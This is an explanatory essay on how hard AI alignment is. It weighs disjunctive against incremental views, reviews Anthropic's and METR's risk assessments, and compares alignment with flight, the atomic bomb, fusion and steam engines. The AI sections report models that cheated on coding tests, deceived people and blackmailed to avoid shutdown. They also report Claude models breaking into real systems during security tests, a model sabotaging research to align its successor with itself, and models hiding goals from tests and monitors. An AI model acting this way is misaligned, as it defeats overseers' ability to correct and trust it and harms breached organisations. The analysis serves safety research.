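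Logic and arithmetic can't settle which default is more realistic. Bensinger reproduces an exchange in which Aryeh Englander told Yudkowsky that uncertainty should make him less confident of disaster, since other experts' more optimistic theories might be right. Yudkowsky answered that a good outcome requires knowing how to steer towards it. He argued that someone who doesn't understand rockets should not expect their rocket to land on target, and that more optimists with different theories won't make it fly. Englander replied that some of those optimists doubt that alignment is like building a rocket. Yudkowsky's answer works if most possible outcomes of building powerful AI are fatal, but the optimists dispute this.

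Bensinger doesn't think a high estimate follows from the structure alone, since NASA usually succeeds in launching rockets even though many things have to go right at once. He uses the disjunctive view of disaster to explain how someone could reasonably arrive at a high estimate, and other arguments to show that the estimate should be high. One is that AI will greatly surpass human scientists soon after it matches them, and another is that nobody yet knows how to control its goals.

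## Arguments that alignment can be worked out piece by piece

Researchers can also work on alignment without deciding whether safety or disaster is the default. They don't know how hard the problem is, so they look first for improvements that would be enough if it is easy, then for ones that would cover harder cases. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he has written that international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

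### Improving the odds without knowing the difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient for alignment. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic considered all three plausible. It aimed a range of research mainly at the intermediate scenario, where it expected to make the most difference, and planned to raise the alarm if the evidence pointed to the pessimistic one.

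Chris Olah of Anthropic turned this into a scale with five marks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the question in theoretical computer science of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Olah drew several views of alignment as probability distributions along the scale.

Partial progress can raise the chance of solving alignment. Suppose there is a 15% chance that alignment is trivial, 30% that it is as hard as building the steam engine, 35% that it is as hard as the Apollo program, 15% that it is as hard as solving P versus NP, and 5% that it is impossible. Researchers who can solve only a trivial problem have a 15% chance of success. If they become able to solve a problem as hard as building the steam engine, their chance rises to 45%, and if they become able to solve one as hard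 as the Apollo program, it rises to 80%.

These gains come from uncertainty about how difficult alignment is. It has only one actual difficulty, and work that falls short of it may achieve nothing. The argument therefore works even if alignment is conjunctive, as long as progress on the easier versions doesn't make the harder ones worse.

That condition may not hold. In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), Sammy Martin pointed out that an inadequate technique can still make an AI system look aligned. It may also make the system more useful, which speeds up AI development while hiding the problem. Anthropic likewise warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until someone builds very powerful AI.

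### Martin's ten levels

Martin replaced Olah's historical comparisons with a list of techniques. For each level of difficulty, the list gives the techniques that would be enough to align transformative AI.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Scaling up AI without training it towards clearly bad goals |
| 2 | Training on people's ratings of its behaviour |
| 3 | Adding ratings from an AI that follows written principles |
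| 4 | Using AI to help people supervise work they couldn't check alone |
| 5 | Using AI to research better methods of supervision as well |
| 6 | Inspecting the AI's internal processes during supervision |
| 7 | Experimenting on dangerous systems while people can still contain them |
| 8 | Working out the theory in advance, because experiments come too late |
| 9 | Replacing deep learning with a new paradigm |
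| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

Martin placed the techniques in use in 2023 between levels 2 and 3, with substantial research on levels 4 to 6. The levels are only ranked, so the step from 7 to 8 may be much larger than the step from 2 to 3. From level 4 onwards, good behaviour in ordinary tests is not reliable evidence of alignment, because the AI may be deceiving its supervisors. From level 8 onwards, experiments don't help, because the dangerous behaviour appears too quickly or only after deployment.

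The higher levels therefore offer less feedback and require more work. Martin's definition of difficulty, the "complexity and effort" that alignment requires, combines the two. But an enormous project can still proceed by testing one component at a time, and a small one can depend on a single idea that nobody has had.

### Dearnaley's estimate in person-years

Roger Dearnaley, an alignment researcher, separated effort from structure in 2026 by estimating how many person-years of work each of Olah's comparisons took.

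| Project | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | About 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 1971–2026 | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety, so far | 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 |

By this count, P versus NP has taken less work than steam engine safety, yet Olah placed it beyond Apollo, so the scale can't measure effort alone. Dearnaley concluded that beyond Apollo, the scale measures how much a problem depends on a new way of thinking, which extra money and staff can't easily provide.

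He guessed that alignment was 10–20% done, which made it harder than steam engine safety but probably easier than the Apollo program. If the work so far amounts to about 10,000 person-years, his middle estimate, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000. He didn't expect researchers to finish in time at the current pace, and wanted the field to grow more than twice as fast.

The numbers are very rough. Dearnaley got most of them by asking AI models. For AI safety, one of Claude's answers was 4,500–12,000 person-years, while one of ChatGPT's was 12,000–26,000. He also counted only safety work for steam engines but all the work for rockets.

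Saying that 10–20% of the work is done also assumes that the work is cumulative. If alignment needs an idea that few people are looking for, most of those 10,000 person-years may have brought it no closer. Dearnaley couldn't rule this out, but he found it less plausible because safety in most fields comes from many layers of precautions and repairs. That is a reason to expect alignment to be incremental, although most of those fields could learn from their accidents.

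### What success with current models shows

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued for optimism in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". He had been nervous in early 2025, when developers were training models much more heavily by trial and error and the resulting models cheated on coding tests, deceived people and would often blackmail someone to avoid being shut down.

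Anthropic measured progress by having one AI system try to provoke another into misbehaving while a third judged the result. On this test, Claude models improved substantially between May and November 2025, and so did OpenAI's and Google's models around the same time. A few additions to Claude's training data nearly eliminated one group of problems, which included blackmail. Leike thought that little of this progress came from models learning to recognise tests, because when Anthropic removed data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, the model became both less aware and less misaligned.

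These results support an incremental view of the problems that developers have faced so far. Leike nevertheless describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models do. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly finds that more capable models have also been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

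Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that easy successes don't rule out a problem as hard as the Apollo program. He thinks current models are mostly well aligned, but that developers can fix these models' faults because they can see them, and have hardly begun to supervise systems whose work they can't understand. The misaligned models developers have caught were also easy to catch, since the models often stated their bad intentions in their reasoning.

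Success in aligning today's models can be weak evidence that alignment is a steam-engine problem rather than an Apollo problem. Suppose the two are equally likely, and researchers would succeed with today's models 95% of the time if alignment is a steam-engine problem and 80% of the time if it is an Apollo problem. Their success would then lower the chance that it is an Apollo problem only from 50% to 46%.

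Hubinger named three ways in which a model could become misaligned and estimated in early 2024 how likely each was to be catastrophic.

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | Evidence by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces an AI with goals of its own | 5–10% | Looks unlikely, so he lowered it to 1–5% |
| Training by trial and error brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
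| Training on long real-world tasks rewards gaining power | 20–25% | Hardly tested, because developers have done little of this training |

If the three dangers are independent, the original estimates imply a 32–43% chance that at least one is catastrophic. Lowering only the first estimate, as the evidence suggests, reduces this to 29–39%. The total changes little because the clearest good news concerns the smallest danger. Hubinger remained worried. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026).

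### Whether being mostly aligned is enough

Later in 2026, failures outside the tests provided further evidence about Leike's progress. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that they weren't. One incident happened in January, the month of Leike's essay, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search had missed some of the transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

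Four cases in so many transcripts is a very low rate, though in most of those transcripts nothing indicated that the model could reach the internet. Rohan Subramani argued in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026) that misalignment would carry more than a 10% existential risk even if AI systems behaved as intended on the vast majority of inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the danger comes from systems that consistently have large-scale unintended goals, although occasional bad goals make such systems more likely.

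The value of partial progress on alignment depends on whether people can recover from each failure. A system that handles a billion requests a day and fails badly on one in a billion would have about 365 bad failures a year. If people can repair the damage each time, making failures ten times rarer prevents 90% of the damage. But if any one failure would be fatal, 36.5 expected failures a year are almost as bad as 365. A second tenfold improvement gives only a 2.6% chance of getting through the year and a third gives 69%, so most of the benefit comes late even though each improvement makes failures ten times rarer.

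### Using each model to align the next

Leike thinks people don't have to align a superintelligence directly if they have an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. This AI would be at a human level, so they could still understand its work. He expects it to come from many small improvements to existing models, so safeguards can improve along with it. By early 2026 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, but the team had made little progress on training models for tasks that are hard to judge.

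One critic of Hubinger's essay compared the plan to a proof by induction. If the current model is aligned and each model can help align a slightly more capable one, the process can continue to superintelligence. The critic also thought people could fail many times and learn from each failure, because no single new model would be powerful enough to take over.

Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope, but worried that a misaligned model could sabotage the research and align its successor with itself. The misaligned model wouldn't need to be capable of taking over, because it could leave that to later models. He also expected the gap between successive models to grow. Another researcher answered that whether the gap grows depends on the units, since a common way of combining benchmark scores shows capabilities rising by about the same amount each year.

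A chain of models is conjunctive if one undetected failure would corrupt every later model. Its success then depends as much on detecting failures as on avoiding them. If each of ten independent steps has a 95% chance of success, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time. If people catch and correct nine out of ten failures, each step succeeds 99.5% of the time and the whole chain about 95% of the time.

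A reader of Leike's essay doubted that detection would stay reliable. Human scientists correct one another partly because they make different mistakes, but copies of one model, or closely related models, may all make the same ones. Writing code or choosing what to plot also involves too many small judgments for people to check each one.

Michael Dickens argued in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* that even an easy problem could be fatal. He imagined an inventor in 1765 who has to build a steam-powered vehicle and will die if it doesn't work the first time. Earlier inventors had built only pumps and other simple machines, which needed no brakes. In the same way, a method that worked on the previous model might fail on a superintelligence, and developers might lose control before they could make even a simple fix. Dickens also thought a company might skip an easy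 solution because it was racing its competitors.

Commenters replied that Olah's steam-engine case probably already assumes that developers can test and adjust their methods, so having only one try would move alignment further along the scale. Others read the scale as measuring total effort, however it is spent. On that reading, Dickens is right that a small effort could still come too late. His argument shows that a fatal surprise is possible, but one commenter objected that it doesn't show that each step towards superintelligence is likely to bring one. Dickens guessed that the risk of extinction would be about 10% if alignment were easy and current methods carried over to superintelligence.

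### Layered safeguards and shared failures

Defence in depth means using several imperfect safeguards. If any one of them can prevent a disaster, safety is disjunctive and can be improved incrementally, because each new safeguard stops some of the failures that the others miss.

If three layers each miss 10% of failures and are independent, together they miss only 0.1% (0.1³). If they all miss the same failures, together they miss 10%, the same as one layer. The middle row of the table shows a case where each layer still misses 10% overall, but 1% of failures get past every layer of the existing kind, perhaps because the AI knows how to hide from all of them.

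| How the layers fail | Three layers miss | After adding a fourth of the same kind | After adding a fully independent fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1% of failures get past all of them | 1.07% | 1.01% | 0.11% |
| They all miss the same failures | 10% | 10% | 1% |

A small shared weakness makes the three layers fail about ten times as often as they would if they were independent. Adding another layer with the same weakness hardly helps, while adding one without it cuts the remaining failures to a tenth.

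Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses by comparing seven alignment techniques under seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques are close to current practice: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and *weak-to-strong* training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. *Representation engineering* finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

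| Condition | The three techniques close to current practice | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept much extra cost | Hold up | Unclear | Holds up |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in jumps | May fail | May fail | Holds up |
| Models learn to deceive early in training | May fail | Holds up | May fail |
| AI systems collude | May fail, except human feedback | May fail | Holds up |
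| Narrow training on bad behaviour spreads to other behaviour | May fail | May fail | Holds up |
| Checking work is no easier than doing it | May fail | May fail | Holds up |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail |

The techniques that developers can most easily use together thus share nearly all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since only the last condition threatens both, but nobody has shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art model. The remaining two techniques have fewer weaknesses but require developers to give up more. One is *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals, and would probably be less capable than its rivals for the foreseeable future.

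Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reasoned about where each technique might fail but didn't measure how often it does, so two techniques with the same weakness might still fail at different times. They also left out monitoring, which developers can add to any of the seven techniques. Their practical advice, which matches the arithmetic above, is that a technique with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

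### What METR concluded about present safeguards

Anthropic relied on several layers of evidence when it assessed its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It also argued that Anthropic's safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the models did have such a misalignment. Some of these arguments share a weakness, because a model that recognises tests could hide both its capabilities and its goals. Anthropic acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

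The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low. In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They found the evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public also made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

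The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted it but did neither. Even with better access, nobody has a settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) points out that outsiders can't easily tell whether a model does well on alignment benchmarks only because training has taught it to game them.

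Limited capability is another layer of protection, but it weakens as AI improves. METR's companion review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Suppose a misaligned model that gets past every safeguard has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and a later model has a 50% chance. The risk would be fifty times as high even if the later model were just as well aligned. To keep the risk the same, developers would have to make alignment and safeguards fail together only one fiftieth as often.

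## Inventions that needed several solutions at once: flight, the atomic bomb and fusion

Powered flight, the atomic bomb and fusion power each had several requirements, and well-informed people made predictions about all three, so forecasters can use them to test ideas about joint requirements. The cases differ in whether inventors could substitute one part for another, how useful partial versions were, and how the predictions turned out.

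### Powered flight

In *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), a lecture to engineers in Chicago, Wilbur Wright divided the problem of flight into three parts: wings that could carry the machine, an engine and propellers that could drive it, and a way to balance and steer it. He thought other inventors had largely solved the first two. An 8,000-pound machine had already lifted itself off the ground, but it failed because nobody could balance or steer it. Flight also needed a skilled pilot, and pilots could hardly gain that skill without a machine that flew.

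Inventors could trade some of these parts against each other. A powerful engine can make up for inefficient wings by driving them faster, and efficient wings reduce the engine power needed. But neither can make up for a pilot's inability to keep the machine level.

Partial versions of an aeroplane are also less useful than partial versions of a ship. Wright compared a boat and a flying machine that both have 1,000 horsepower. If the boat can do 40 miles per hour, it can still do 4 with a single horsepower, because the power it needs rises with the cube of its speed. A flying machine that does 50 miles per hour might need to do at least 25 to stay up, which would take at least 500 horsepower, so with 400 it could not fly at all. Wright thought this was why people solved travel by land and water in the nineteenth century, starting with small achievements, and left flight for the twentieth.

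Inventors got around this by testing the parts without building a complete aeroplane. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, relied on gravity instead of an engine and made about 2,000 glides from hilltops before a crash killed him in 1896. Wilbur Wright credited him with being the first to understand that balance had to be solved before the other problems, but estimated that he had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. Wilbur and his brother Orville wanted much more practice, so they took their gliders to a windy beach at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, where they could also fly them as kites.

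| Part | How the Wrights tested it in 1900 and 1901 | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | Flew the gliders as kites in measured winds | The 1901 wings lifted about a third as much as they had calculated |
| Air resistance | Measured how hard the wind pulled on a glider | The frame caused much less resistance than they had expected |
| Sideways balance | Twisted the wings so that each side met the wind at a different angle | This worked much better than shifting the pilot's weight |
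| Up-and-down control | Flew one wing by itself as a kite | At small angles the centre of lift moved backwards, which explained why the 1901 glider was hard to control |
| Pilot skill | Glided down sand hills | After they flattened the wings, they controlled glides of up to 389 feet |

After the disappointing lift measurements, the brothers built a small wind tunnel in Dayton, Ohio, and compared about 200 wing shapes. They used the results to design a better glider, which they flew hundreds of times in 1902. The wind tunnel results also helped them design propellers, because they treated each blade as a wing moving in a circle. By 1903 they only needed to add an engine and propellers to a type of machine they could already fly. The gliders had almost no commercial value, but they were stable intermediate forms, like Hora's subassemblies, because the brothers kept what they learned from each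 one.

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown unpiloted models more than half a mile in 1896, so he built a larger, piloted version with a 52-horsepower engine, over four times as powerful as the Wrights'. His pilot had no gliding experience. The machine fell into the Potomac River on both attempts, in October and December 1903. Langley blamed the launching gear, while others blamed a weak frame. The attempts were too short to provide much evidence about whether the controls would have worked.

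Like the clicks from Simon's defective safe, the Wrights' separate tests let the brothers get one part right before the others were ready. The tests were less reliable than the clicks, though, because the parts of an aeroplane affect one another. Wright warned that kite tests were never wholly convincing until gliding confirmed them.

Forecasts of flight in 1901 were cautious. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had built gliders, introduced Wilbur Wright's lecture by saying there was some hope that people would eventually fly "for some limited purposes at least". Wright told the same audience that the age of flying machines would arrive once someone had solved balance and steering. But he admitted in a 1908 speech that he had privately told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years.

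The Wrights flew in December 1903, a little over two years later. They made four flights in one day, the longest lasting 59 seconds. According to American Heritage, it was October 1905 before they had a practical aeroplane, one that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour.

### The atomic bomb

An atomic bomb depends on *fission*, in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus and releases energy and more neutrons. If those neutrons split further nuclei, they start a *chain reaction*. Let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and a single fission leads to an average of 1/(1 − k) fissions, including itself. That is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. If k is above 1, the reaction can grow until the material blows itself apart. When k is 2, the number of fissions after 80 doublings is about 10²⁴, roughly the number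 of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

A nearly complete bomb has essentially no explosive yield, but physicists could measure their progress towards a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team counted neutrons as they built the first reactor layer by layer in Chicago in 1942, and could tell from the counts when the chain reaction was about to become self-sustaining.

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) shows the requirements for building an atomic bomb as a tree of "ands" and "ors". A country needed the ideas of fission and a chain reaction, a major political commitment, and a working bomb design with the material to fill it, but it could choose between two kinds of bomb.

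| | Uranium-235 bomb | Plutonium bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the material | Very hard, because uranium-235 is chemically identical to the rest of the uranium | Easier, because a reactor makes plutonium and chemists can separate it |
| Setting it off | Relatively easy, by firing one piece into another | Very hard, by crushing the plutonium inwards with explosives |
| Natural uranium used by the US | About 10 tonnes per bomb | About 500 tonnes for several bombs |
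| Cost to the US | About three times as much | Less, and it produced more bombs |

The United States pursued both and finished the first bomb of each kind within three days of the other. It also tried several ways of separating uranium-235. Centrifuges didn't work well enough during the war, though small teams later made them about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. Late in the war, the Americans found that different methods worked best at different stages of separation, so they ran them in sequence instead of choosing one.

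Pursuing two kinds of bomb helps less if they share requirements. Suppose the shared requirements had a 50% chance of being in place, and each kind of bomb then had an independent 60% chance of working. Pursuing one kind would give a 30% chance of a working bomb, and pursuing both would give 42%. Even if both kinds were certain to work once the shared requirements were in place, the chance would be only 50%.

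Political commitment was one of the shared requirements, and it also determined how many routes a country could afford. Ord notes that the American programme spent about $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. Missing a single idea could be as damaging as a lack of money. A bomb that relied on slow neutrons would have heated up and broken apart before it could explode properly. The Americans did not consider fast neutrons for two years, until the British told them about the problem.

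The best-known forecast came from Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, in September 1933. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that he told the British Association that experiments had proved hopes of releasing the atom's energy to be "moonshine". In a fuller text of the speech, Rutherford was more careful, saying that people could not control atomic energy to any commercially valuable extent and that he believed they probably never would.

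Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about the speech in a newspaper. Soon afterwards, he realised that an element could sustain a chain reaction if it released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. He didn't know of such an element, and he couldn't interest other physicists in the idea. He first suspected beryllium, partly because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, which he later assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

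Fermi's team had been splitting uranium since 1934, but thought they were making heavier elements. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938. In the previous six years, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction. When the news of fission became public in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible. By late April, Joliot-Curie's team had published measurements indicating that fission released enough neutrons to sustain one, and Germany had begun a secret nuclear project.

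One discovery therefore changed expert opinion about a chain reaction within months. Opinion about a bomb changed more slowly, because many scientists doubted that any country could separate enough uranium-235. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, six and a half years after Hahn's discovery and less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech.

### Fusion power

Fusion joins light nuclei, usually the heavy forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium. The fuel has to be hot enough and dense enough, and stay that way long enough, for the reactions to produce useful energy. Physicists often multiply the fuel's density, its temperature and how long it holds its heat to get the *triple product*.

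Of the three quantities in this score, only density and time can substitute for each other. Wurzel and Hsu (2025) explain in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that a machine with half the density can compensate by holding its heat twice as long, but neither quantity can make up for a low temperature. For instance, an American experiment called MagLIF reached a triple product similar to the level associated with breaking even, but at about 30 million degrees. That level assumes about 230 million degrees, so MagLIF was much further from breaking even than its score suggested.

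The table gives triple products for some of the machines in their data, in thousands of electronvolts (a unit of temperature) times seconds per cubic metre.

| Machine | Year | Triple product |
|---|---|---|
| ZETA | 1957 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| T-3 | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| PLT | 1976 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Alcator C | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| TFTR | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| JET | 2023 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ITER (planned) | 2039 | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

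From ZETA to TFTR, the score rose nearly 900,000-fold in 38 years, doubling about every 1.9 years. ITER, an international project in France, aims for about nine times TFTR's score. At the earlier rate, someone would have reached that level around 2001. No *tokamak* (the doughnut-shaped magnetic machine that most of these projects use) has beaten TFTR's score in the three decades since TFTR set it. JET's later experiments were designed for other purposes, such as running for longer.

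Even steady progress in the triple product would have produced very uneven progress in energy. In a steady magnetic machine, about a fifth of the fusion energy stays in the fuel and heats it. If this covers a share s of the heat that the fuel loses, outside heating has to supply the rest, and the *gain*, the fusion energy divided by the outside heating, is

Q = 5s / (1 − s).

The gain is 1 when s is 17%, 5 when s is 50% and 45 when s is 90%. At 100% the fuel stays hot without outside heating, which is called *ignition*. The gain rises steeply as s approaches 100%, just as the number of fissions does when k approaches 1. JET reached a gain of only 0.37 in 2023, so tokamaks have yet to achieve most of this rise.

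The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California has already crossed a similar threshold by a different method. It fires 192 lasers at a small container, and the resulting X-rays crush a capsule of fuel. In August 2021 its record yield jumped from 170 kilojoules to 1.3 megajoules, as Physics Today reported. In December 2022 it became the first fusion experiment to produce more energy than went into the target, with 3.15 megajoules out for 2.05 in, according to the Polish institute IFPiLM.

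By April 2025 the yield had reached 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF. This was 2.7 times the earlier yield with only 1.5% more laser energy, and the laboratory credits a better target and improved laser delivery. Past the threshold, the triple product stopped being a useful guide. Wurzel and Hsu point out that it falls in NIF's best shots because the burning fuel blows itself apart sooner.

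This is still far from a power station. NIF's lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot, so 8.6 megajoules is about 3% of that. A power company couldn't use such a machine, but this partial success is already useful for maintaining the American nuclear arsenal. In October 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used a 3.6-megajoule shot to test how plutonium samples from nuclear weapons would withstand radiation.

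Energy gain is also only one requirement for a power station. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) calls the conditions for gain one of many equally important factors in commercial success. Enki AI's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Tokamak Supply Chain* lists other unsolved problems, such as making walls that withstand years of heat and neutrons, and producing tritium inside the machine.

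Fusion researchers were still making progress on individual parts of the problem in 2026. Lee (2026), in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*, describes a Swiss model that predicts how much heating a tokamak needs before its fuel suddenly holds heat better, an effect physicists have known about since 1982. Britain's main fusion machine reached its highest pressure yet, according to World Nuclear News' *Latest MAST Upgrade experiments achieve milestones* (2026).

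The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems hopes to be the first to put the parts together. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that its demonstration tokamak, SPARC, would be nearly complete by the end of the year and would start operating in 2027. By July, the company expected to finish construction in early to mid 2027, according to Fusion Energy Base. The company also plans a 400-megawatt power station in Virginia for the early 2030s, as Nuclear News' *From SPARC to ARC* (2026) reports, but does not yet have permits or all the money for it.

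Early forecasts of fusion were too optimistic. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. John Nuckolls, who pioneered laser fusion at Livermore in the 1960s, calculated that ignition would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy. Ignition took two million, as Livermore's director recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). Nuckolls had only a pencil and a one-dimensional simulation, which left out many of the ways an implosion can go wrong.

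### What the classification would have predicted

A forecaster who called flight conjunctive in 1901 would have been right to give little weight to a powerful engine on an uncontrollable machine. But the forecaster would have overestimated the remaining wait by counting requirements that other people had nearly met. The Wrights' separate tests shortened the wait further because they let progress accumulate. Wilbur knew that most of the problem was close to solved, but one bad season discouraged him enough to guess that flight was fifty years away.

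The same forecaster would have been right to expect no yield from the bomb project for years and then a very large one. But in 1933 nobody could have written a complete list of requirements, because nobody knew about fission. Rutherford correctly judged that the methods he knew would not produce useful power, but he mistakenly treated them as a guide to what people would discover later. By the spring of 1939 someone could have written the list, and the most likely mistake was to assume that the whole project depended on one method of separating uranium.

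For fusion, the classification would have kept a forecaster from using the rising triple product to predict when commercial power would arrive. Ignoring the trend because it had no commercial value would also have been a mistake, since it showed that ignition was getting closer. Neither the trend nor the list of requirements would have let a forecaster predict that tokamaks would go three decades without a new record.

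These cases are weak evidence of how often conjunctive projects succeed. Flight and the bomb are famous because they worked, and a sample of famous inventions leaves out most failures.

These examples also don't settle how powerful the first working version of an invention will be. Christiano, Ngo and colleagues debated this in 2021 because they disagreed about whether the first AGI would have a large impact. Christiano argued that new technologies usually start as poor prototypes, like the Wrights' first aeroplane, and matter only after much more investment. Rob Bensinger replied that physics determines how powerful a first version is, and that the history of steam engines and telescopes would not have helped anyone predict the power of the first nuclear bomb.

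Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought history still provided a starting estimate. If one technology in twenty had had a sudden large impact, he would start with a 5% chance that a new one would too, and raise it if the technology relied on entirely new physics, as the bomb did. He saw no comparable reason to raise it for AI, because he didn't think the human brain was fundamentally different from existing neural networks. Bensinger thought general intelligence was a special case, since humans had used it to take over the world.

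## Technologies that improved by accumulation and how often technologies jump

Flight, the atomic bomb and fusion power are of little or no use until several parts work together. But people bought steam engines and solar panels even when these were still very inefficient, and engineers went on improving them for decades.

### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pushed a piston down into the partial vacuum. The spray cooled the cylinder at every stroke, so the engine burned a lot of coal to reheat it. Coal mines bought the engine anyway because their fuel was cheap.

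Engineers measured an engine's efficiency by its *duty*, the pounds of water it could lift one foot per bushel of coal. Most of the figures in the table come from Nuvolari's *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (2004). The last row is a minimum, based on an 1838 complaint by a sceptic, G. H. Palmer, that engineers in Cornwall were reporting more than double the duty of James Watt's best engine (Nuvolari, *Data for engineering design*).

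| Engine | Duty (millions) | Gain over the row above | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Newcomen engine, 1769 | 5.59 | n/a | n/a |
| John Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1772 | 9.45 | 1.7-fold | 0.76 |
| Watt's early engines | 18 | 1.9-fold | 0.93 |
| Watt's mature design | 26 | 1.4-fold | 0.53 |
| Cornish engines by 1838 | Over 52 | Over 2-fold | Over 1 |

The one large invention in this history is Watt's separate condenser. Watt first tried small changes to a model of Newcomen's engine and found that they could not work. Keeping the cylinder hot saved fuel, but some of the water sprayed in to condense the steam then boiled and spoiled the vacuum, while cooling the cylinder enough for full power wasted coal. In 1765 Watt avoided this trade-off by condensing the steam in a second vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot.

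The condenser roughly doubled the duty of the best earlier engine, which accounts for 0.93 of at least 3.2 doublings, or at most 29% of the progress. Counting Watt's later refinements as part of the condenser's contribution raises its share to at most 45%. These shares are rough, because the table mixes average engines with good ones. A bushel of the Welsh coal used in Cornwall also weighed 94 pounds, compared with 84 for Smeaton's coal from Newcastle, so some of the gain came from having more coal in each bushel. Averages from Cornwall alone show a larger jump for Watt. Smeaton found an average duty of 7.1 million there in 1779, and *The Cornish Pumping Engine* gives 19.6 million for seventeen Watt engines in 1793.

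An invention's share of past progress also doesn't show what would have happened without it. William Symington built a rival engine that condensed the steam at the bottom of the cylinder, beneath a second, floating piston. In trials in 1791, two of these engines reached 16.6 and 17.1 million, while two of Watt's reached 20.5 and 22.2 million. Engineers could therefore get much of the benefit without Watt's exact design, though Symington still had to find a way to keep most of the cylinder hot.

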